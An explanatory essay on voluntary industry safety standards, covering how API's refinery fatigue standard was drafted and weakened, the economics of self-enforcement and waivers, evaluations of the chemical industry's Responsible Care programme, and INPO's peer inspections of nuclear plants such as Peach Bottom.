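# Voluntary industry safety standards under self-enforcement and routine waivers

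## How a voluntary safety standard is written, enforced and waived

A voluntary safety standard is a technical or management rule that an industry or a standards body writes and that no law requires firms to adopt. Examples include rules on the walls of pressure vessels, the testing of oil well valves, and the number of consecutive shifts a refinery operator may work. Usually a joint committee of representatives from several firms, sometimes with outsiders, drafts the standard, debates the text and votes on it. Under self-enforcement, the firms then check one another's compliance or pay a body they govern to do it. A firm that cannot or does not want to meet a requirement may ask for a waiver, which lets it depart from a rule that stays in force for everyone else.

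Firms have practical reasons to bind themselves in this way. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, the management scholar Lenox (2003) puts the threat of government regulation first, and adds pressure from activists and customers and the reputation that firms in one industry share. But a rule that starts out strict may constrain nobody after two decades of lenient inspections and granted waivers.

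### From proposal to published text

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, accredits the organisations that write standards and approves the standards they submit. There are about 14,000 American National Standards, according to ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025), though accredited organisations also publish standards without going through ANSI. Standards submitted to ANSI must meet its minimum rules of due process (ANSI, 2025): anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, no single interest may dominate, the developer must document consensus, and people who object may appeal. A standard on fatigue among refinery workers shows how these rules work.

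On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that can recommend changes but not order them, investigated and concluded that the operators who let a tower overfill were probably exhausted. They worked 12-hour shifts, some of them for 29 days in a row. The board found no federal rule or industry standard on fatigue. In March 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to jointly lead the writing of an industry standard that would, at a minimum, limit hours and days of work.

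API sought participants in the way ANSI expects, advertising in ANSI's bulletin and in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and approaching labour representatives directly. Staff of the safety board (CSB) conceded in *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) that such efforts normally count as openness. But they objected that the resulting committee had one to three people from the union, roughly 15 to 20 from refining, chemical and construction companies or their associations, and fewer than five others, one of them from the consultancy API had hired to write the standard's technical guide. The union walked out over the imbalance in August 2009. API replied that the union was trying to strengthen its bargaining position rather than protect workers, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2009).

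ANSI customarily considers a safety standard's committee balanced if no interest category holds more than a third of the votes. By the CSB staff's rough counts, industry held at least 15 of the fatigue committee's 22 seats, or 68 percent, before the union left, just enough to carry a two-thirds vote without other support. Whether such a committee passes the balance test depends largely on how the categories are drawn. The American Petroleum Institute's *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025) describe a traditional model with a third of the seats each for operators and users, for manufacturers and service suppliers, and for a general interest category. Companies can fill two of those thirds and still satisfy the rule. ANSI also tests for dominance only if an interested party alleges it in writing. The CSB's staff thought the fatigue committee could meet the one-third limit only if every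 company counted as a separate sector. Yet the board accepted that another committee the union had left, which worked on a companion standard on safety indicators, met ANSI's requirements, naming openness, balance, consensus and due process.

The proposed standard then goes to a ballot. At API, a majority of voters must return their ballots and two-thirds of those must approve, according to the institute's representative in World Oil's *The standards development process, part 3* (2024). This means a few dozen people at most decide what a whole industry will call good practice. In a 2019 ballot on lubricant base stocks, reported by Fuels & Lubes, API issued 21 ballots and received 20: 15 in favour, four against and one abstention. Excluding the abstention, 79 percent voted in favour, and the measure passed.

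Anyone who votes against a draft must give a reason, and under ANSI's rules the developer must try to resolve the objection and tell the objector in writing what it did and why. If they cannot agree, the objection goes to all the voters, who may then change their votes. If a revision alters the requirements, the draft goes back to the committee, according to World Oil's *The standards development process, part 2* (2024). Other developers have stricter rules. ASTM, another large standards organisation, requires a two-thirds vote in the subcommittee and then 90 percent in the main committee, with one official vote per company, according to its training slides, *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026). A single objection there halts the item until the objector withdraws it or two-thirds of the official voters find it unrelated or unpersuasive and give a written rationale.

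ANSI requires developers to hear appeals about procedure, including claims that a technical point never got a fair hearing, but lets them choose whether to hear appeals about substance. A union that thinks a limit is dangerous can therefore insist that the committee consider its evidence, but it has no right to appeal the limit itself. In August 2025, API cut the time for filing an appeal from 30 days to 15. ANSI's own review board can reject a standard that is unfair or contrary to the public interest, based on the developer's file.

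Firms supply most of the experts because the people who know how, for example, a distillation tower behaves during start-up mostly work for companies that run them, and those companies pay for the months that committee work takes. ANSI forbids undue financial barriers to joining, which holds down fees but doesn't cover participants' salaries. Relying on industry experts produces a text that engineers can apply immediately, but the experts tend to favour what their companies already do. API partly acknowledges this by defining a "recommended practice" as a document that communicates recognised industry practices.

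API published its fatigue standard, Recommended Practice 755, in April 2010. In standards language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice that a firm may ignore while still claiming to conform. The first edition used "should" for having a written fatigue policy, naming a manager responsible for it, assessing staffing needs and considering fatigue when investigating an accident. It used "shall" mainly in a section on individuals, which required employees to report when they were too tired to work safely, although API's own technical guide said that people judge their own fatigue badly. The limit on consecutive 12-hour shifts was seven in normal operation and 14 during outages, when a unit is shut for maintenance. API acknowledged in the guide that no peer-reviewed study had examined 14 in a row for workers who commute. Britain's safety regulator warned employers that consistently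 working to the standard's limits would be unacceptable in Britain.

This account comes from a draft by agency staff who wanted a stronger text, and a more mixed committee might have settled on some of the same numbers. The second edition, which API issued in May 2019 after the staff's public criticism and with the union participating again, offers a rough comparison. It changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made exceptions harder to approve where the fatigue risk was greatest. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records these changes and the board's decision to close its recommendation as acceptably met, almost 14 years after issuing it. The board judged the wording and the process, and its summary has no figures on the hours refinery workers actually worked. Insurance Journal (2019) noted that union officials had in the past called the standard too easy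 for managers to bypass.

Nine years between editions is long but within the rules. ANSI asks for a review every five years, allows extensions, and ends a standard's approval at ten years if the developer has neither revised nor reaffirmed it. The developer may withdraw a standard or abandon a draft without a committee vote. At API, only representatives of member companies may sit on the policy committees that manage whole programmes of standards. Members therefore keep considerable control over whether a text reaches the vote that the balance rules govern.

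### Who checks, and what a violation costs

ANSI's approval certifies how a standard was developed, not whether refineries follow it. ANSI leaves compliance to others, and industries have set up several levels of enforcement.

The weakest form of enforcement is a firm's own declaration that it complies. ANSI uses this method, alongside audits, for the standards developers it accredits. They confirm each year on a form that their procedures meet its requirements, and ANSI (2026) warned them that failing to return the form puts their accreditation at risk. The next level is peer review, in which engineers from other member firms visit a plant. They know where problems usually go unnoticed, but they also know that their hosts will be inspecting them next year. A third-party auditor has no plant of its own to protect, though the firm under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. A stronger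 measure than an audit is expulsion from the association or programme. The strongest is loss of market access, when a gatekeeper outside the regulated firms, such as an insurer, a big customer or a licensing agency, refuses to deal with a noncompliant firm.

A firm can take part in a voluntary safety scheme without anyone being able to hold it to its commitments. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), a commentary on the review of AI models before release, distinguishes review, in which parties exchange information, from accountability, which also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way of judging conduct against commitments. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes and so has an interest in recommending them, but the distinction also applies to refineries.

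Declarations, peer visits and audits affect the chance that somebody finds a violation. Expulsion and exclusion from the market determine what the violation then costs. A firm that looks only at money will comply when the two multiplied together exceed the cost of complying:

p × S > C

Here p is the chance of detection, S is the firm's loss from the sanction, and C is the cost of meeting the standard. In an invented example, compliance costs $10 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent. A sanction of $50 million then gives an expected loss of $10 million, which leaves the firm indifferent, so the sanction must exceed $50 million to make compliance the cheaper choice. Better inspection can substitute for a harsher penalty. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, any sanction above $20 million is enough.

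More auditing can make up for a smaller penalty only if the penalty still exceeds the cost of compliance, and expulsion from a trade association tends to fall short of that. Suppose (again an invented figure) that membership is worth $5 million to the firm in lobbying, shared research and reputation. Even if inspectors caught every violation, the firm would lose $5 million by cheating and $10 million by complying.

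Lenox explains that an association mostly cannot punish its members more harshly because antitrust law stops competitors from jointly boycotting a rival or raising its costs, and fines imposed by an association invite the same suspicion. New England lobstermen have been known to cut the trap buoys of a neighbour who overfishes, but an association of chemical or oil companies has no lawful equivalent. Members must agree to accept any penalty and can resign if they dislike it, so the association cannot make a firm bear a penalty greater than the value of its membership.

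Expulsion may still matter by affecting which firms join. Lenox reports a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join in at least one programme and cleaner firms in another, and the programmes that avoided attracting poor performers were those with a history of expelling members. He offers the link as a conjecture, and four programmes are a very small sample for testing it. It is plausible, though, because a firm that expects to fail an inspection gains little from joining if it will soon be publicly expelled.

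The formula also omits the savings from compliance, which can prevent accidents that the firm would have had to pay for. If compliance saves the firm an expected $6 million in the invented example, its net cost falls to $4 million, and a sanction above $20 million is enough at the original 20 percent. Some scholars believe that embarrassment before peers can deter a firm as a fine would. This embarrassment belongs in S but is very hard to quantify.

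A government can raise S without writing its own standard. In incorporation by reference, a regulator cites an industry standard in a rule, which makes the standard legally binding. According to API's procedures, an authority may then mandate the recommendations as well as the requirements, so a "should" that the committee chose as a compromise can become law. In the United States, a federal rule incorporates a particular edition, and a later revision by the committee has no legal effect until the agency updates the citation. Incorporation also shifts the power to grant waivers, because a firm that wants relief from the legal duty has to ask the agency.

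Even where nobody incorporates the standard, a regulator, court or insurer may be able to step in when self-enforcement fails. This possibility affects the firm's decisions only to the extent that the firm expects one of them to act.

### Asking to be excused

A firm can apply for a waiver instead of complying or cheating, and if waivers are cheap, the penalty hardly matters. In the invented example, a firm that can get a waiver for $1 million in paperwork and extra precautions will do so rather than spend $10 million on compliance or risk a $50 million penalty. An inspector who visits after the waiver is granted will find no violation.

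Relief from a standard can be a waiver, alternative compliance or a revision. Suppose a standard allows 14 shifts in a row and a refinery wants 16. If the refinery gets permission to run 16 this spring while all others stay at 14, it has a waiver, which many sectors call an exemption, departure, deviation or exception. If it gets permission because it claims that its alertness monitoring makes 16 shifts at least as safe as 14, that is alternative compliance, which preserves the standard's safety aim if the claim is true. If the committee raises the limit to 16 for everyone, that is a revision. Refineries then no longer need a waiver to run 16 shifts, so the number of waivers in an industry can fall because the industry has relaxed the rule.

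Revising a standard requires a ballot. Under API's procedures, even changing a single "shall" to "should" is a substantive change, which must be voted on and any objections answered. A waiver can have the same effect for one firm with one official's signature. Something similar holds for government. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) searched American federal law and found about one word that alleviates an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They argue that agencies face far weaker procedural checks when they excuse someone from an obligation than when they impose one.

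*Unrules* also separates dispensations, which an agency grants to a particular applicant, from carveouts, which the drafters build into the rule. The fatigue standard had a large carveout that doubled its limit for outages, and refineries did not have to request it. The unit that exploded at Texas City was starting up after a planned outage, so the looser limit applied to the same conditions in which the exhausted operators had been working.

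Waivers have legitimate uses. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, begins from the fact that general rules sometimes fit a particular case badly. Technology can change years before the next five-year review, and a requirement can outlive its purpose. A designer may come up with a machine that the committee never imagined, for which the rule makes no sense or makes things worse. Emergencies can make compliance impossible. Without waivers, companies would also have to keep to the methods of the year in which the committee last voted, and could not test alternatives. If a rule requires a weekly inspection by eye, for example, and a company believes that a sensor works better, nobody can find out until the company is allowed to try the sensor and skip some inspections.

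How much a waiver reduces protection depends on its terms, including who grants it. An agency with no stake in the schedule can easily refuse a request. Refusing is harder for a manager who needs the plant running by Friday, or for an association whose largest members are the applicants.

The burden of proof may matter more still. An applicant who must show that the alternative is as safe has to produce evidence, but if the grantor must show that it is dangerous, a lack of evidence favours the applicant. In its guide to the fatigue standard, API argued that a company with a full fatigue-management programme could reasonably be allowed more flexible hours, because the programme would make up for them. CSB staff answered that nobody had shown that it would, and that the standard did not require most parts of the programme. The flexible hours were a form of alternative compliance, granted in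 advance to a whole industry on the assumption that the programme would compensate.

Coglianese and colleagues describe how widely a lenient test of equivalence can apply. American law lets a medical device skip full safety review if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and by 2011 only about 1 percent of devices entered the market through the full procedure. Devices cleared under this exception accounted for 70 percent of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009. The exception had become the usual route to market, so its share of recalls does not prove that it was more dangerous.

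An end date on a waiver obliges someone to review it. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements because, an official later recalled, the agency did not think the matter important at the time. The exemption had no end date, and for decades ships discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes, bringing in zebra mussels, which clog municipal pipes and do millions of dollars of damage a year. Waivers without end dates also accumulate, and the person who approves a new one may never see the total.

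Conditions on a waiver can preserve part of the protection. Federal rules for nuclear plants limit specified staff to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours and 72 hours in any seven days. According to the CSB's staff, a plant may waive these limits only in an emergency or when safety or security is at stake, and only after a supervisor has reviewed the worker's previous 14 days to check for fatigue. Publishing waivers lets outsiders compare cases. ACUS recommends written, public explanations, a stated duration and equal treatment of firms in similar positions.

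ACUS also advises agencies that have granted many similar waivers to consider rewriting the rule. An industry may have a long waiver list because the requirement is obsolete, in which case it should be revised. But the requirement may instead be sound but expensive, in which case each waiver removes some protection and revision would remove the rest. Telling which is true requires evidence of what happened to the firms that received waivers, which few grantors collect unless they made it a condition of the waiver.

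The four things to find out about any industry that works this way are who wrote the standard, who checked compliance, who could grant waivers and on what terms, and what happened.

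## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Since 1989, the main trade association for American chemical companies, now called the American Chemistry Council and then the Chemical Manufacturers Association, has required its members to adopt a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. For about 15 years it relied mainly on members' own reports, and then it began requiring certification by outside auditors. Over the same period, federal law required chemical plants above a modest size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners were members. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members, which is seldom possible for a voluntary standard.

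### A shared reputation after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more, according to the management scholars Barnett and King in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). The accident soon hurt other chemical companies too. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. A Dow Chemical vice president later recalled learning that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident.

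The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, according to polls cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls also suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

Barnett and King treat this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can damage for all the others. Each firm pays the full cost of its own precautions while its rivals share the benefit, so each has a reason to do too little. A very large company may act anyway. DuPont, for example, had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it could gain from improving that reputation even if smaller firms did nothing.

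Barnett and King used share prices to test whether firms shared a reputation. They collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that had injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal, and tracked the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each one. They compared each firm's return with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards.

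The improvement came because accidents at members' plants did less harm to other firms than before. Non-members' shares gained as much as members' did, so members were paying for a benefit that the whole industry received.

These results concern the damage an accident did to other companies and do not show that accidents became rarer or milder. Barnett and King think that members became better at explaining themselves. The programme had them open their plants to thousands of tours, and the association improved its emergency centre, which put local responders in touch with industry experts. But Barnett and King did not measure communication directly, and anything else that calmed investors after 1989 could have contributed. They did check whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the results, and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster.

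A chemical association can do well by improving its members' reputation, even if they pollute as much as before. This differs from a fishing community, which will soon run out of fish if it protects only its reputation.

### Codes without targets

The association's members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks), employees' health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers.

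The Responsible Care codes required firms to adopt certain practices but didn't specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste and releases without specifying an amount, and ranked producing less waste above recycling or treating it. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

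Members had little reason to ask for a waiver because, from the start, the standard gave them the discretion that other industries grant through waivers. Each company set its own targets and chose how to meet them, and the association told members to move "at the pace that's right for them" as long as they reported progress.

Each member also assessed its own progress on the codes once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so. It contacted companies that seemed slow and offered them help, an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association considered embarrassment its best means of pressure, since few chief executives like to hear in front of their peers that their company is behind.

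Outsiders had trouble judging how reliable the reports were. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, by the economists Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but the reviewers looked at management processes and did not audit compliance with regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

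### Who joined

Economists would expect such a programme to suffer from adverse selection. In insurance, for example, people who know they are ill are the keenest to buy cover, and the insurer cannot easily tell them from the healthy. In Responsible Care, a firm with a bad record had the most to gain from looking like everyone else. After an accident or in a lawsuit, it could cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a firm joins if membership relieves it of outside pressure and it then makes less effort.

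King and Lenox found that members in 1990 polluted more than comparable firms and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Members were also larger, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. These findings are consistent with the prediction based on a shared reputation, because big and famous firms have the most reputation to lose.

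But dirty firms could also have joined for good reasons. A company that has not yet made the cheap and obvious improvements can learn the most from its competitors' engineers. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join or that clean ones left between 1991 and 1996. Whether the selection of dirty firms did any harm depends on what members did after joining.

### Did members clean up faster?

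King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, starting three years before the programme took effect. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report if they have at least ten employees and handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals.

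A pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so the authors weighted them. They divided the pounds released by the size of spill at which federal law requires emergency action, which is one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant's total, E, was the sum of these figures over 246 chemicals:

E = Σ (pounds released ÷ spill threshold)

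They also had to allow for the fact that big plants emit more than small ones and that some products are dirtier to make. For every year and every narrow line of business, they estimated how emissions varied with the number of employees. This gave a predicted figure, E*, for a typical plant of the same size and type. A plant's relative emissions were the difference:

RE = E − E*

A plant with a predicted figure of 50 and an actual figure of 80 (invented numbers) would be 30 above its peers. King and Lenox standardized these differences, averaged them across each firm's plants, weighting each plant by size, and counted a year-to-year fall as an improvement.

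From 1990 to 1996, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, after adjustments for size, visibility, line of business and starting level. The gap was small, about 6 percent of the standard deviation between firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

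They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. This difference did remain when they compared firms with their own past. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were falling behind as the industry got cleaner.

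King and Lenox mention that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to firms outside Responsible Care, which then cleaned up under pressure. If so, the programme reduced pollution by non-members, and comparing them with members would make this success look like a failure.

King and Lenox attribute members' failure to improve faster than non-members to the lack of sanctions. Supporters of self-regulation had argued that embarrassment, new professional norms and shared know-how would change firms' behaviour without formal penalties. These influences should have been strongest on the worst polluters, which were over-represented among members. King and Lenox conclude that too many firms benefited from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required, and suggest that well-informed outsiders may have to administer the penalties. They contrast the programme with the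 nuclear industry's peer inspections, which had the backing of a government regulator.

This is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. Responsible Care had no sanctions throughout the years they studied, so they could not compare members who risked expulsion with members who did not. The codes also had no numerical targets, so even a strict enforcer would have struggled to punish a company for failing to achieve an "ongoing reduction" when a small one would meet the requirement. Weak enforcement would have produced much the same figures as undemanding codes.

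### Correcting for who joined

Companies chose whether to join, which complicates any comparison of members with non-members. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, and more effective if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to get around this problem by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If political pressure in New Jersey led Dow to join, its Louisiana plant would also become a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The paper uses characteristics of a company's other plants, such as local political pressure, to isolate the part of membership that did not depend on the plant under study. For single-plant companies, it uses other predictors,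 including whether the company belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that Responsible Care membership did not, on average, reduce toxicity-weighted pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel more than a year of the average 6 percent annual decline. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, compared with an average decline across all plants of 4 percent a year.

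The method works only if a company's plants do not share their improvements. If engineers in New Jersey find a cleaner process and send it to a plant in Louisiana, conditions in New Jersey directly affect pollution in Louisiana. The study includes statistical tests of this assumption, but large chemical companies employ people to move techniques between plants.

The unadjusted figures favour the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent at the others. This may be partly because members started out dirtier, since King and Lenox found that firms with high relative emissions usually improved faster the following year. The case against the programme therefore depends on the adjustments being right. The two teams used different methods and both found no benefit, which strengthens the conclusion, but their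 emissions data came from the same source.

Plants report those emissions themselves. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have been more careful or more honest than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. Comparing each firm with itself over time would remove a constant difference in honesty. But if Responsible Care itself taught plants to find and report more of their releases, reported pollution could rise while actual pollution stayed the same. The output data are also poor. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose production fell by 20 percent might enter the change in the federal database as 0.8, 8 or 80. They used the number of employees instead, but that is also misleading if a plant automates.

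### Fewer accidents, for a time

The evidence on accidents was more favourable to the programme in its early years. Li and colleagues report that the same two economists found significantly fewer accidents at members' chemical plants than at comparable ones from 1988 to 2001. When Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010, the advantage had disappeared. They suggest that only the companies that joined early became safer, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

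A plant can have fewer accidents and still pollute more. An explosion injures the company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and stops production. Barnett and King found that an accident with an average number of injuries also cost the responsible firm about 1.4 percent of its market value within five days, and a worker's death a further 2.6 percent. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, who may never find out where the pollution came from. Because accidents cost the company itself so much, preventing them may satisfy the compliance condition even without penalties.

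Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that safety measures are in every plant's own interest. They use it mainly to explain why certification brought no further gain, but it also fits the earlier difference. The two records also cover different things. The accident database includes deaths and incidents that put several workers in hospital, which are rare, while the emissions inventory totals a year's releases. A plant that installed better pressure valves but kept venting the same solvent would improve only its accident record.

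### Outside auditors arrive

In June 2002 the association approved compulsory third-party certification. Members had to start obtaining certificates in 2005 and finish the first round by the end of 2007. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then replaced the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that did not comply. Li and colleagues describe other pressures: by 2002 federal regulation had caught up with the codes, the programme had lost outside support, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it.

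The 2005 change allowed a new comparison. Researchers could measure the difference at members' plants before and after it, then subtract the difference at non-members' plants over the same years. Anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule, would then cancel out.

In the raw counts from Li and colleagues' 2014 draft, members' plants had 32 accidents in the ten years before 2005 (3.2 a year) and 23 from 2005 to 2010 (3.8 a year). Non-members' plants went from 5.9 to 6.0 a year. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), covered 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, adjusted for differences between them, and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. With so few accidents, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate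 improvement.

Emissions are easier to study because every reporting plant has a figure for every year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants over the same period and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. A 2013 conference draft by the same three economists had reported that certification reduced members' emissions. People still cite the draft as evidence that audits worked, but the published result should replace it.

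Neither study fully isolates the effect of certification. The association adopted a security code in 2002 and a new management system in 2003, and the change of leadership came at around the same time. These changes affected only members, so subtracting the non-members' trend does not remove their effects. Companies also had three years' notice of the audits. Any that brought their plants up to standard before 2005 would have raised the baseline for judging later years, making certification appear less effective than it was.

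King's own account is more favourable. He writes that later research suggested the reforms had helped, citing a 2005 paper he wrote with Lenox and a third author. It found that members were more likely than before to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the paper appeared in the year compulsory certification began, so it cannot show what effect the audits had.

A more basic limit is that the auditors certify management practices. They can confirm that a company sets goals, assigns responsibility and reviews its progress, but a company with modest goals may pass as easily as one with ambitious ones. Certification made it more likely that someone would notice a member ignoring the codes, but it did not add a numerical target to the pollution code.

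### The programme today

Responsible Care still commits members to continuous improvement in health, safety, security and the environment. Under the certification rules that Li and colleagues described in 2014, a member must renew its certificate every three years. It can choose between the association's management system and a version that combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The second option suits companies whose customers already expect an ISO certificate.

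Li and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. By then the programme was about 25 years old and auditors had completed two rounds of certification. Barnett and King mention reports that the new leadership disciplined some members for lax behaviour, so the association may have used milder penalties. The lack of expulsions gave companies little reason to fear losing their membership, but it does not prove that members ignored the codes, since a company that fails an audit can correct the problem and remain a member.

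The American Chemistry Council's *Environmental, Health, Safety & Security* page reports that since 2017 member companies have cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 45 percent and nitrogen oxides by 19 percent, and have reduced water consumption and energy intensity by 5 percent each. If the figures are accurate, the fall in sulphur emissions is large. The page gives no comparable figures for chemical companies outside the programme, which might have achieved the same reductions by switching fuels or obeying the same regulations. It also gives no percentage for members' toxic releases, which King and Lenox and later researchers measured.

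The association claims that its members' safety record is four times better than that of American manufacturing as a whole, which includes foundries, sawmills and meatpacking plants. According to the same page, injury and illness rates across all chemical manufacturing are far below the manufacturing average, so a chemical company outside Responsible Care would probably beat that average too.

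## Nuclear power: peer inspection and exemptions from the fire rules

Two accidents in the 1970s shaped how American nuclear plants manage safety. After a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, wrote a strict fire rule and then granted plants hundreds of exemptions from parts of it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the utilities founded their own inspectorate, which became the usual example of successful self-enforcement. Plants have therefore faced demanding inspections by their peers while being exempt from parts of the NRC's fire rule.

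### Inspection by other utilities

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. Later that year the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta, to set standards for running plants, inspect them, and share the lessons from each plant's mistakes. The utilities pay for INPO, and their executives govern it.

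The utilities' motive was much like that of the chemical companies after Bhopal. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because utility executives believed that a serious accident at any plant could shut down all the others. But the utilities were better placed than the chemical companies to act on this belief. There were only a few dozen utilities, and all of them joined. Most had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling each other how to run a reactor better.

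INPO's private papers on one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, show how an inspection worked. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a 12-page letter with attachments to a director of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin, a top executive at the company, then forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's evaluators, working with peers from other plants, watched the staff at work and compared what they saw with written objectives. The objectives were broad. Under one of them, operators had to run the plant safely and reliably, and a utility would be unlikely to ask for a waiver from that. The evaluators made it more demanding by writing specific findings, such as that supervisors rarely watched their staff, and by checking at the next visit whether the plant had fixed the problems. They presented the results at an exit meeting, and at Peach Bottom the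 chief executive and chief operating officer attended. INPO also gave each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5.

According to Rees, INPO's president showed these ratings to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly rated utility had to sit among executives whose plants might go out of business because of his. The chemical industry had also relied on embarrassment in front of peers, but its members graded themselves.

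The public saw neither the ratings nor the reports. INPO argued that staff would hide their mistakes if the findings could appear in a newspaper, a lawsuit or a hearing on electricity prices. Secrecy also let evaluators be blunt. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold safety reports that INPO had given it in confidence. Researchers and people who lived near a plant therefore had little idea what INPO thought of it.

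### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. At the exit meeting, the team gave the chief executive, James L. Everett III, a paper containing opinions that INPO kept out of its formal reports. The evaluators wrote that managers were unwilling to confront or correct their staff, and that the plant's managers thought head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

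INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985. Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", and INPO rated the plant 5. Everett's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate sent another letter. In April 1986 a small team returned to check progress. That month Pate also met Everett and his deputy privately about an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants, although INPO existed largely to spread such lessons.

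In June 1986 the regulator, the NRC, proposed a $200,000 penalty for errors by four licensed operators and described the operations staff as generally complacent. INPO evaluated the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers first told the company's management what they had seen. When that failed, they told the NRC.

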